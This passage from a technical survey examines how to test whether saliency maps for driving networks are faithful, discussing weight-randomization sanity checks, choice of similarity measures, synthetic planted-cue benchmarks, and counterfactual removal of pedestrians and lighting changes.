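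For example, if Grad-CAM on a steering network combines feature maps that respond to lane lines or kerbs but never to the sky, randomizing the steering layers can change the balance between lane lines and kerbs, but no choice of weights can give the sky a nonzero score. The sky correctly scores zero in the saliency maps from before and after randomization, which raises their similarity.

Strongly active features also tend to stay influential. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of units, and every unit in the strong group is at least ten times as active as any unit in the weak group. A second theorem in the paper implies that when random weights give the strong group a positive total contribution, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. With four times as many weak units as strong ones, the bound rises to about 6%. So if a convolutional layer responds strongly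 to lane lines, they will usually dominate the steering output even when it is computed with random weights. A correct saliency map would then still mark the lane lines, even though the network would steer the car uselessly.

Binder and colleagues saw this pattern when they randomized the upper part of the classifier VGG-16 with five sets of weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation still marked a fish's outline and a person's facial features, and still left lakes and grass unmarked. They also randomized one layer of ResNet-34, a classifier whose skip connections carry signals around each block of layers. Its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly have changed. Transformer planners such as UniAD and PlanT also have skip connections, so anyone randomizing a single layer of a planner should check how far the planned path moved before judging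 the map.

None of this excuses VisualBackProp, whose map stays the same even when nothing in the image affects the steering.

The argument helps explain why two kinds of test rank saliency methods differently. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each image one by one with a blurred copy, and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, although they do badly on randomization tests.

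The occlusion result isn't decisive either. Binder and colleagues concede that covered images are unnatural and that the results depend on how they are covered. Occlusion also checks whether the marked regions matter to the trained network, while randomization checks whether the marks come from its weights. A map that always traces lane lines could do well on occlusion with most competent steering networks and still fail to reveal one that steers by lampposts. For an engineer checking whether a network has learned shortcuts, a clear failure on randomization remains the more worrying result.

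Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. In the version published at a computer vision conference in 2023, they similarly warn against making the test the primary criterion for choosing a method.

### When the obvious map is also the right one

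A random network can be a poor comparison even when every layer is random. A trained lane-keeping network may use the lane lines to steer, and a random network's saliency map may also highlight them because they are strong edges. The two maps would then look alike even though the trained network's map is correct.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the test. In images of handwritten digits, the digit is the only object, so we would expect any sensible map to mark only the digit. Yona and Greenfeld propose comparing the trained and random networks on several tasks, including artificial ones in which the right map differs from the obvious one.

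In one experiment, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. One photograph came from five classes that determined the label, the other from five classes that never did. They then trained a ResNet18 classifier to name the relevant object, which it did with about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave positive scores to both halves of the image for a random network and for a ResNet18 without this extra training. For the newly trained network, both methods gave positive scores only to the espresso. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, therefore passed this one.

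Yona and Greenfeld ran similar tests with digits. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images, then trained one network to identify the shape and a second to identify the digit. Each network's map marked the object it needed for its task. They conclude that the randomization test provides no basis for preferring the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, and that it may be too weak a requirement to distinguish between existing methods.

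The experiments show convincingly that guided backpropagation can respond to training. They don't show that it responds to the layers nearest the output, because the compared networks also differ in their lower layers. VisualBackProp might pass the same kind of test for that reason. An engineer therefore needs to test separately trained networks to see whether training affects the map at all, and a network with only its steering layers randomized to see whether the output affects it.

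### Signs and the layout of the road

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the researchers who devised integrated gradients, also objected to an early workshop version of the weight test in *A Note about*. The workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random and trained networks give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 handwritten digits and found that the correlation between the two networks' integrated gradients maps fell to zero when they kept the signs of the attributions. Adebayo and colleagues reported signed correlations as well in their later, better-known paper.

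Shared black pixels explained much of the earlier similarity, but after leaving them out, Sundararajan and Taly still found a correlation of about 0.4 between absolute scores. They traced this to the integrated gradients formula, which multiplies by the input. When they multiplied the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the results correlated at 0.424 on average. A correlation of 0.4 was therefore about what two networks with nothing in common would produce. Sundararajan and Taly say the workshop paper hadn't shown the method to be untrustworthy, but they add that this doesn't make it trustworthy.

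*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also finds that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, whatever the weights. Its conclusions about image classifiers did not transfer directly to text classifiers, so they would need checking before being applied to driving networks.

Road images could produce a similar effect without any black pixels, because they usually have road below and sky above. For example, a frame might be half sky, with every pixel at 0.9, and half road, with every pixel at 0.3. Multiplying these pixels by two independent sets of random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero gives two maps. Using absolute values, a sky score exceeds a road score in about 80% of comparisons, and the expected rank correlation between the maps is about 0.26, compared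 with zero for signed scores.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, uses controls that would also help with driving networks. Using five sets of random weights, it compares the trained model's map with the randomized models' maps, the randomized models' maps with each other, and both kinds of map with the input. On a driving network, the correlation between two randomized networks' maps of the same frame would show how much similarity the road layout and network design produce alone. Without that figure, the correlation of 0.56 that Safaei and colleagues found on their steering network is hard to interpret. A high correlation between the randomized networks' maps would also be a problem, because it would mean that much of every map comes from the input image.

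### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) responds to several of these objections with two new versions of the weight test. Both can randomize the network from the input end upwards, so that trained lower layers don't keep feeding the same features to the randomized layers above.

The smooth version of the test removes noise from the maps before comparing them. The experimenter adds slight random noise to the image 50 times, averages the 50 maps from the original network, does the same with the randomized network, and measures how similar the two averages are. As expected, gradient methods looked worse under this test, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore biased the original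 test, but the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

The efficient version compares the maps' entropy instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is (ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained, and a positive value counts as success because a random network should give a less orderly map. Suppose 90% of the pixels in a trained network's map fall in the lowest of ten bins and 10% in the highest. The map's entropy is 0.33. If the fully randomized network's scores spread evenly over all ten bins, the entropy is 2.30 and the result is about 6.1.

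This version avoids rewarding noise in the original map, but it doesn't measure where the scores are. If randomization moved every bright pixel from the lane lines to the sky, the entropy would stay the same and the result would be 0. A constant map has an entropy of 0, so if randomization makes a network's map blank, the result is −1, the worst possible. This matters for driving because the YOLOP maps that Safaei and colleagues tested became nearly constant with random weights.

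The test's rationale is also harder to apply to steering networks. Hedström and colleagues expect a disorderly map because a randomized classifier spreads its probability over many classes, but a steering network outputs one number instead of class probabilities. Even on classifiers, none of the ten methods reached the entropy of a random map, and no method was best on every combination of network and dataset.

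Neither version has become a settled replacement. Hedström and colleagues added both to Quantus, a software library for testing explanations that also lets users choose the order of randomization. That order can determine the outcome. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method for explaining why a network places two images close together or far apart, and reports results for all three orders on one pair of images, a bee and a fly. At the fourth layer tested, the correlation with the original map was 0.02 when randomization started from the output, −0.18 when it started from the input, and 0.92 when only that layer was randomized. The paper concludes that the method depends strongly on the network, which fits the first two figures. The 0.92 doesn't show whether the method is insensitive to this layer or the layer hardly affects the output.

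### The verdict depends on the similarity measure

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, cite the objections to randomizing from the output but still use that test as a complementary check. They randomized the weights of VGG-16's last three layers and compared the maps before and after by three measures, where lower values mean that the map changed more. One of the saliency methods they tested is their own SplitLRP, which applies layer-wise relevance propagation to a network rewritten as the difference between two networks with no negative weights.

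| Method | Edge directions | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.99–1.00 | about 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |

SplitLRP looks slightly more sensitive to the weights than integrated gradients when measured by SSIM, but it hardly responds when measured by rank correlation. Both results can be true if the scores change while the pixels keep their order. If a lane line still ranks above a kerb and the kerb above the road surface, an engineer will draw the same conclusion from the maps before and after randomization. Zimmermann and Loho reasonably treat SplitLRP as insensitive, and suggest that very large values inside the rewritten network mask the effect of the last layers.

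Cosine similarity can mislead in the opposite direction, because scores that are all positive and nearly equal always give a high cosine. It multiplies two maps' scores position by position, adds up the products and adjusts for the overall size of each map's scores. If three objects score 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 in one map and 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in the other, the cosine is 0.95, although the order is exactly reversed.

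Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, tested a small transformer that classifies medical images and produces its own map of 196 image patches. After all the weights were replaced with random ones, the map's average cosine similarity with the original was 0.963 over 28 images. But the rank correlation was −0.163, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The map had barely changed by cosine similarity, even though the patches a user would look at first were mostly different.

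The choice of measure also affects comparisons between methods. Integrated gradients looks far more sensitive than RISE by cosine (0.628 against 0.999), but less sensitive by top-10% overlap (0.225 against 0.096). The overlap therefore doesn't support Angelakis's claim that integrated gradients is the most clearly sensitive method on all the measures. PlanT's attention scores are never negative, so cosine would be a poor choice there too. Top-k overlap, reported with its chance level, is more informative for a user who wants to know which objects mattered most, as is signed rank correlation if the method gives signed scores.

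The result can also depend on whether researchers compare maps or the calculations behind them. *Playing the Network Backward* randomized an image transformer and found that the routes by which relevance travelled back had changed about as much as those of a fully random network. Yet the map still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the original. The paper acknowledges that the map still fails, and an engineer who sees only the heatmap does not benefit from the change in the routes.

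### A pass on one network is not a pass on another

A pass applies only to the method, network, output and similarity measure tested. For example, Padmanabhan and colleagues single out Faster R-CNN among their object detectors for failing when they used guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad to explain the position of a bounding box's right-hand edge.

Some methods pass for reasons that can't apply to steering. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* describes a method that compares the gradients of all the class scores, instead of using only the chosen class's gradient, and sets pixels classed as irrelevant to zero. A network that outputs a single steering angle has no other classes to compare.

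Grad-CAM needs a separate test on PilotNet because it averages each feature map's gradients over all positions. Adebayo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM passed on Inception v3, but that network averages each final feature map before classifying the image, so every position in a map has the same gradient and Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information. PilotNet's steering layers give each position its own weights, so the gradients can differ. Suppose one feature map detects lane lines, and its gradient is +1 on the left half of the image and −1 on the right half. The average is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the map zero weight even if steering depends only on that map.

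Chalom (2024), in *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, a master's thesis at the University of the Witwatersrand, relies on Grad-CAM's earlier pass, describing the technique as "validated by Adebayo et al." Chalom reproduced the original PilotNet setup and trained six convolutional networks of different designs. The thesis combines their Grad-CAM maps with labels for parts of the scene, in a scheme called GradSUM. Chalom concludes that three of the networks learned meaningful contextual information and the other three did not.

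The cited study tested Grad-CAM on classifiers and showed that its maps respond to the weights, but not that the maps are correct or that a weak map means a network has learned little. Chalom's two simplest networks had overall activation percentages close to zero, which Chalom takes as a sign that they learned too little that was useful or became overtrained on features irrelevant to safe driving. A network with PilotNet's design could give the same result while steering by the lane lines, if the gradients on the left and right cancel. Chalom may still be right about these two networks, because they drove well on the training data and poorly on other data, which is better evidence than their maps.

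## Can a cue be planted in driving scenes so that the right map is known?

A randomization test can show that a saliency map depends on the network, but not that the map is correct. An experimenter can make part of the correct map known by planting a cue in the training scenes, and then check which attribution methods find it. The published benchmarks of this kind use simple synthetic images, and most of their networks are classifiers. I found no such benchmark for a driving network, though several driving studies come close.

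### What determines the labels and what the network uses

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". Label truth is the set of features that a data-generating program uses to determine the label. Network truth is the set of features that influence the trained network's output, whether or not they determine the label. A saliency map has to match the network truth, but someone who writes a simulator knows only the label truth.

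Suppose a simulated driver brakes whenever the car ahead brakes, and the simulator places a yellow sign beside the road in exactly those scenes. The labels depend only on the car ahead, but a network could predict them perfectly by responding to the car, the sign, either one, or only both together. A saliency map that marks the sign would be right for a network that uses the sign and wrong for one that uses only the car. Testing on more scenes from the same simulator wouldn't distinguish these networks.

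Some benchmarks nevertheless infer what a network uses from its accuracy. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) place circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds and the networks reach about 99% accuracy, so they assume that a correct map marks only the shape. The networks can't reach 99% from the backgrounds, but to tell an empty circle from a filled one, they have to use the area inside the outline, which is background when the circle is empty. If the reference map leaves that area out, a map that correctly marks it loses points.

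Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, label each image with a function of how many circles, squares and crosses it contains, using weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. They argue that a network that has learned the function must have learned the weights too. This is reasonable if the three counts vary independently, since a network that ignored the crosses would then make errors, but it doesn't show which pixels the network uses to count them. They check their reference maps against maps from LIME, which they chose partly because more than 5,000 papers cite it. If the two sets of maps had disagreed, this check could not have shown which was wrong.

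Accuracy can replace an intervention only when the test images contain every combination of the cues. If two cues always appear together, researchers have to separate them deliberately.

### A lead car and a roadside sign

A definition in Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues' (2025) *GABRIL* states precisely what the experimenter has to check. It divides whatever produces a camera image o into the factors S that a good driver needs and the confounding factors T, which may accompany the right action without being a reason for it. A driving network π is robust to T if

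P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t)) = P(π(o) | do(S = s, T = t′))

for every choice of s, t and t′. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the factors, instead of waiting for scenes in which they happen to have those values. A good driving network satisfies this equation. A planted-cue test needs a network that violates it by a measured amount when T is the cue.

The following design applies this to the car and the sign. All the numbers are invented for illustration. The experimenter trains two networks with the same architecture to output a braking strength between 0 and 1. Half of the training scenes are braking events. In network A's training scenes, the sign appears in every braking event and in no other scene, while in network B's it appears in a random half of all scenes. The experimenter then renders each of 200 test scenes four times, with and without the braking car and with and without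 the sign, changing nothing else. The table gives the average outputs.

| Scene | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Car only | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Sign only | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.92 |

In network A, adding the sign raises the braking by 0.68 when there is no car and by 0.64 when there is one, an average of 0.66. Adding the car raises it by 0.28 without the sign and by 0.24 with it, an average of 0.26. These averages are the Shapley values of the two cues, and they add up to 0.92, the full difference in braking between an empty road and a scene with both. Network B barely responds to the sign. The experimenter therefore knows which cue matters more to each network without computing any maps.

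Measuring all four combinations also helps when cues are redundant, because removing only one can then have little effect. If a third network braked at 0.90 for either cue alone and at 0.92 for both, only the scenes without the car would show how strongly it responds to the sign. Those scenes would also give the clearest test of a map, because the car couldn't account for any of the braking.

The experimenter scores the maps only after this check. The sign's share of a map's mass is the sum of the absolute scores on the sign's pixels divided by the sum over the whole image. On an image of 200 by 66 pixels, a sign of 12 by 11 pixels covers 1% of the area, so its share is 0.01 if the map has equal scores everywhere. The table shows hypothetical results for three kinds of map on the scenes with both a car and a sign.

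| Kind of map | Sign's share, network A | Sign's share, network B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the network | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Traces edges | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spreads evenly | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The edge-tracing map puts the same share of its saliency on the sign for both networks, even though network B hardly uses the sign. That share is twelve times what the sign's area would predict by chance. Road signs have strong outlines by design, so a map can exceed the chance share just by tracing edges. The difference in share between the two networks is therefore a better score. Both networks saw the sign equally often in training, so this difference can't come from the sign being new to one of them.

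Coarse methods are also limited in how much of their mass they can place on the cue. On an image 200 pixels wide, each of the 17 positions in NetSVF's deepest feature maps would cover a full-height column about 12 pixels across. Even a Grad-CAM map that marked the right column would put only a sixth of its mass on the sign. That is a fair criticism of the map's precision, but it doesn't mean the map marked the wrong cue.

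Another difficulty is that network A's training scenes never contain the sign without the car or the car without the sign. Two of the four test combinations are therefore missing from its training, which may partly explain its outputs on them. The experimenter can avoid this by adding sign-only scenes labelled "brake" and car-only scenes labelled "don't brake", so that all four combinations appear in training and the network has to use the sign. But no real driver behaves this way, so the network no longer resembles one that has picked up a shortcut from ordinary driving.

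### Synthetic benchmarks

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, use labels that force the network to follow a chosen rule. Their 64-by-64-pixel images show a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4), all white on black and randomly placed. Any of the three can be missing, which gives 12 combinations. A simple rule gives the label 1 whenever the large box is present. Complex rules require both boxes, or use the large box's presence to determine whether the label depends on the small box or the letter. Before scoring any map, Kim and colleagues test the trained network on new images of every combination to check that it follows the rule.

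A map counts as successful if more than half of its total attribution falls on the relevant objects. This is demanding, since the large box covers only 2.4% of the image. With the simple rules, most methods met the standard on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the older, related method DeConvNet did not. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed for every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. With the complex rules, only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation did so, and only on one rule. Integrated gradients, among the best methods overall, marked essentially every object whichever rule the network followed.

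The plain gradient had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests, so a method can respond properly to the weights and still put most of its scores in the wrong place. Adding an irrelevant object also drew attribution away from the relevant one, even though the network's rule hadn't changed, which is worrying for traffic scenes.

The black background probably affects the ranking, because gradient times input and integrated gradients can give black pixels a score of zero, leaving only the objects to mark. The plain gradient does not have this advantage. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below the standard, even with simple rules. Camera images of roads are much more like those photographs than like a black background.

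Some combinations have no correct place for the map to mark. If the rule is "1 for a large box" and the scene has no large box, the output is 0 because the box is missing, and Kim and colleagues list no object that the map should mark. Similarly, a driving network may accelerate because there is no car ahead, and a heatmap can't highlight a car that isn't in the image.

CLEVR-XAI, another early benchmark, by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), uses networks that answer questions about pictures. As Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover describe it, each question depends on only one object, and a map is correct if it marks only that object. Arras and colleagues compared 11 methods this way. The reference map comes from the question, so it is a label truth, and it holds for the network only if the network uses that object to answer.

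FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), takes its reference from changes in the network's output. Its synthetic birds belong to 50 classes, each defined by a combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail. According to Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, the benchmark deletes one part at a time, restores the background behind it and records how the output changes. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is within the training distribution. Domeniconi and colleagues say the final score averages three measures: whether the map covers the necessary parts, whether its scores correlate with the measured changes, and whether it marks the right parts when the target class changes.

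The 2026 framework by Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti applies this procedure to silhouettes of the birds. Some classes differed only in colour, so 47 classes remain, with 47,470 images. The table compares six methods' maps with the measured importance of each part. Similarity is the overlap between the two, where 1 is a perfect match. The AUC measures how well the scores separate relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance level.

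| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME comes last on one measure and first on the other. According to the paper, this is because LIME and KernelSHAP first cut the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background, but fail to give each part the right credit. The top three methods are effectively tied on similarity. Their scores vary between images with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the average over the 470 validation images has a standard error of about 0.02.

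The same paper's experiment on tables of numbers shows how a reference can favour one method. The gradient has a similarity to the reference of 0.980, against 0.642 for integrated gradients. But the reference is the change in output when a feature drops by one of 100 small steps, which is almost the definition of a gradient. If the reference had been the effect of setting the feature to zero, the order might well have been different. Intervening on the network bases the reference on the network's actual behaviour, but the experimenter still has to choose an intervention that matches the question.

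Reference maps can also expose bad evaluation scores. Domeniconi and colleagues used their shapes and FunnyBirds to test scores that researchers rely on when they have no reference map. One of these, Average Drop, dims the image wherever the map is low and measures how far the network's confidence falls. A map that marks the entire image leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect result. On both datasets, Average Drop tracked map quality worse than any other score tested.

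### The score depends on the network too

A low score against a reference map may reflect the network rather than a poor attribution method. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, trained a classifier on chest X-rays and compared its Grad-CAM maps with regions that radiologists had outlined. For atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, the hit rate was only 0.11. They then trained one copy of the network further so its maps moved into the outlines, and another so its maps moved out. The hit rates became 0.58 and 0.03, while the classifier's AUC stayed between 0.83 and 0.84. A benchmark that used only one of these networks could have rated Grad-CAM as decent or useless, depending on which one it used.

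The extra training may have changed which part of the lung the network uses, in which case the new maps could be right. Or it may have changed the maps while the network went on using the same pixels. The hit rates can't show which happened. In the design with the car and the sign, the four combinations establish what each network uses, so if a map misses the sign in network A, the reason can't be that the network was using something else.

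How easily training can shift a map also depends on the method. Baniecki and colleagues repeated the experiment with other methods and three network designs, and measured how many of the top-scored pixels fell inside the outline. The difference between the two kinds of extra training reached 0.24 for SmoothGrad but never exceeded 0.01 for layer-wise relevance propagation. The small difference could mean that the method is robust or that its maps respond weakly to the weights, as Sixt and colleagues had found for several methods of this type. A benchmark should therefore include several networks that use different cues, so that a method can't do well with nearly fixed maps.

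### What the German traffic sign experiment tested

Of the synthetic image datasets for testing explanations, *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to driving. It contains 105,500 rendered images of 211 German traffic sign classes, 500 for each class. The rendering program controls the lighting, the camera angle, the pole, the shadow of a nearby tree, and camera effects such as noise and motion blur. It records these settings for every image and supplies a mask of the sign. The images are realistic enough to train on, since a network trained on them was 98.3% accurate on real photographs of the 43 classes that the synthetic and real datasets share.

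The explanation experiment used very little of this. Sielemann and colleagues took a ResNet-18 classifier trained on real photographs and computed KernelSHAP maps for synthetic images with three levels of motion blur. The pixel ratio, which is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the sign, was 0.74 without blur, 0.63 with moderate blur and 0.58 with strong blur. The network's measured robustness also fell, from 0.90 to 0.84.

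The experiment assumes that a good explanation mainly marks the sign. That assumption is based on the image's label, not on what the classifier uses. If the blurred images led the classifier to rely more on the background, a faithful map would have a lower ratio, and the experiment would count the map as a worse explanation. Blur also smears the sign's edges into the surroundings, which could lower the ratio if the mask follows the sharp outline. The images are close crops around the sign, so 0.74 is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each image the sign covers.

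The same program could support a real planted-cue test. An experimenter could put a tree's shadow on every training image of one speed-limit sign and on no others, then switch the shadow on and off after training. The network tested would still only name signs, which is a very different task from steering or braking.

### Cues planted in driving scenes

Driving researchers have mostly studied planted cues as a cause of bad driving. The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' retelling, the training images are taken from inside the car and show a brake indicator light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the traffic lights outside. But braking turns the light on, so a network that relied only on the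 light would never start to brake. Researchers call relying on such a shortcut causal confusion. The example is an illustration without measurements, but the correct saliency map for such a network would clearly mark the dashboard.

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) planted cues of this kind in the driving simulator CARLA. Icons along the top of each frame showed the driver's actions: a red circle for braking and an arrow for the steering direction, with the arrow's thickness indicating the throttle a moment earlier. The icons had no effect on the traffic or on the driver whose actions the network had to imitate. Networks trained on these frames drove worse. The paper's own method, which trains the network to respond mainly to objects that a vision-language model identifies as important, scored 62.4 without the icons and 44.7 with them on familiar routes, and 30.2 and 26.8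 on new routes.

This has most of what a planted-cue test needs: camera images, a driving output, and a misleading cue in a known position. But Gong and colleagues don't change the icons in a single frame and record how the output responds, so a lower driving score is consistent with causal confusion but doesn't measure how much a particular braking command depended on the red circle. The paper's saliency maps come from the vision-language model and serve as training targets. Finishing the test would require computing attribution maps for the driving network itself and measuring how much of the attribution falls on the icons.

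Four other driving studies have some of the needed pieces, but none scores image saliency maps against a planted cue. In *CausalCity* (2021), McDuff, Song and colleagues present a simulator that lets an experimenter control the weather, the traffic lights and each car's route, so planting a cue would be easy. They used it to test whether algorithms could predict cars' paths and work out which cars were following others. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) labels the objects in a scene as active, dormant or distractors, then tests driving models' answers and planned paths. Those labels describe which objects ought to matter, so they are another label truth. *What Do They See?* measures the network's response, using 3,062 pairs of real images with and without one object, and Lusvarghi and Gozalvez remove objects in CARLA, but both use objects that were already in the scene.

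### Editing pedestrians and lighting

Interventions on ordinary driving networks can also show how wrong an assumed reference would be. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real camera frames by either painting out a pedestrian or darkening and tinting the image to look like night. For each edit, they measured the average distance between the old and new planned paths over 2.5 seconds, which they call F for the pedestrian and I for the lighting. The change of light gives the car no reason to choose another path, so F should be much larger than I if the network uses the pedestrian properly.

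A separate object detector, used to check the edits, found the pedestrian in all the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian painted out, and 89.9% of the night versions. The researchers also painted patches onto empty road to estimate the effect of the painting itself, which accounted for 5% to 17% of the removal effect.

In all six driving networks tested, the lighting moved the plan further than the pedestrian did. The average F was 0.23 to 0.47 times the average I. Part of this could be because pedestrians are harder to detect in the dark, but the ratio was still only 0.30 to 0.64 for the edits that the detector confirmed. Three networks planned to drive faster at night, one of them by 37%.

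A planned path can also move for the wrong reason or in the wrong direction. In 246 scenes from Singapore, Yang, Huang and colleagues found 121 cases in which the pedestrian's presence moved the path by at least half a metre. The new path left the pedestrian more room in 43 of these cases and less in 42. The recorded car was often stationary, so they also replayed the scenes at 4 and 8 metres per second. Across all speeds and networks, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person would be in 787 cases. With the pedestrian visible, the path moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these (1.9%).

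The study scores no saliency maps, but it gives a strong reason not to use pedestrians as a reference answer. In those 787 cases, the typical plan hardly depended on the pedestrian, with a median change in planned distance of at most 0.08 metres for any network. Heatmaps that highlighted the pedestrian in each case would look excellent and score well on a benchmark that assumed the pedestrian must matter, even though they would misrepresent what the typical plan depended on.

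The comparison with lighting needs more caution because the night edit changes every pixel, while the removal changes a small patch. A larger I for the night edit therefore doesn't mean that a network relies more on brightness than on people in ordinary daylight. The networks also only planned from recorded frames and never drove the car. One of them, SimLingo, was trained in a simulator and had not been given real images before.

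### Faint, spread-out and moving cues

A method that misses an obvious sign with a large measured effect has clearly failed, but finding the sign is an easy test, and real shortcuts can be much harder to see. The distorted lampposts that misled PilotNet, for example, were partly too subtle for people to notice. Kim and colleagues describe their benchmark as a rough optimistic upper bound on how well methods will perform in realistic settings, and their results with stadium backgrounds support this.

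An experimenter could find where a method stops working by fading the sign in steps and remeasuring its effect on braking at each step. To continue the invented example, suppose that at a quarter of the original contrast, the sign's average effect on network A is still 0.60, but its share of the map's mass has dropped from 0.36 to 0.05. The method would then be missing a cue that the network still uses. If the effect has fallen to 0.04 at a tenth of the contrast, a low share is correct. Training new networks on fainter signs would be a separate test, but if the sign is harder to learn than the car, the network may use the car instead, leaving no planted cue to find.

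The scoring method fails for cues that cover a large area. A sign that fills 1% of the image can receive up to a hundred times the share of the saliency expected by chance. A tint over half of the image can receive at most twice its expected share, and a change in overall brightness always has a share of 1 because it covers the whole image. One partial solution is to tint only the left or right half, chosen at random, and compare a network that uses the tint with one that doesn't. A global cue such as the night edit has no correct location. The map might highlight every surface in the scene, and an engineer couldn't tell from it that the network was responding to darkness.

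Motion is harder still, because a heatmap shows positions. The original PilotNet receives one frame at a time and can't use motion, but some newer planners receive several. Suppose the sign shifts two pixels to the left between two frames before every braking event and two pixels to the right otherwise, with random starting positions. Neither frame alone predicts the braking. The experimenter can confirm that the network uses the motion by swapping the two frames, which reverses the movement without changing any pixel values. A faithful map would then mark the sign in both frames, but a network that brakes whenever both frames contain a sign, moving or not, could have the same map. The nearest published evidence is from Kim and colleagues' tests, where the methods did much worse on complex rules, in which the output depends on how several objects combine, than on rules about a single object.

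## Do the highlighted objects change the plan when they are removed?

Counterfactual removal tests a saliency map without a planted cue. The experimenter deletes a highlighted object and checks whether the plan changes. The argument for testing saliency claims by changing the scene comes from research on video games.

### Claims about game-playing agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how researchers use saliency maps to explain networks that learn to play Atari games by trial and error. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to explain what the agent had learned. Only 3 had further experimental evidence. One drew on maps from more games, and the other two changed the picture to see how the agent reacted.

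Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

- **Distortion** changes the pixels but not the state of the game. Most saliency methods do this when they blur or cover part of the image.
- **A semantics-preserving intervention** changes the state of the game but keeps the concept under test, for example by mirroring the board.
- **A fat-hand intervention** accidentally changes something else that matters, as moving the player to a new position can.

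All three have equivalents in driving scenes. Covering a cyclist with a grey patch is a distortion. Mirroring a whole scene, including the side of the road people drive on, preserves its meaning. Deleting a van is a fat-hand intervention if doing so reveals a pedestrian hidden behind it.

Atrey and colleagues' main example is Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the area around a tunnel through the bricks, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. Using a version of the game whose state they could set directly, they shifted the bricks sideways to move the tunnel. It became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the left,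 but the original pattern still didn't return.

This is good evidence against the general claim about tunnels but weaker evidence against the maps, because the agent may respond differently to tunnels on the left and on the right, in which case a faithful map should change too. Testing the map would require filling in the tunnel and recording whether the agent moved the paddle differently.

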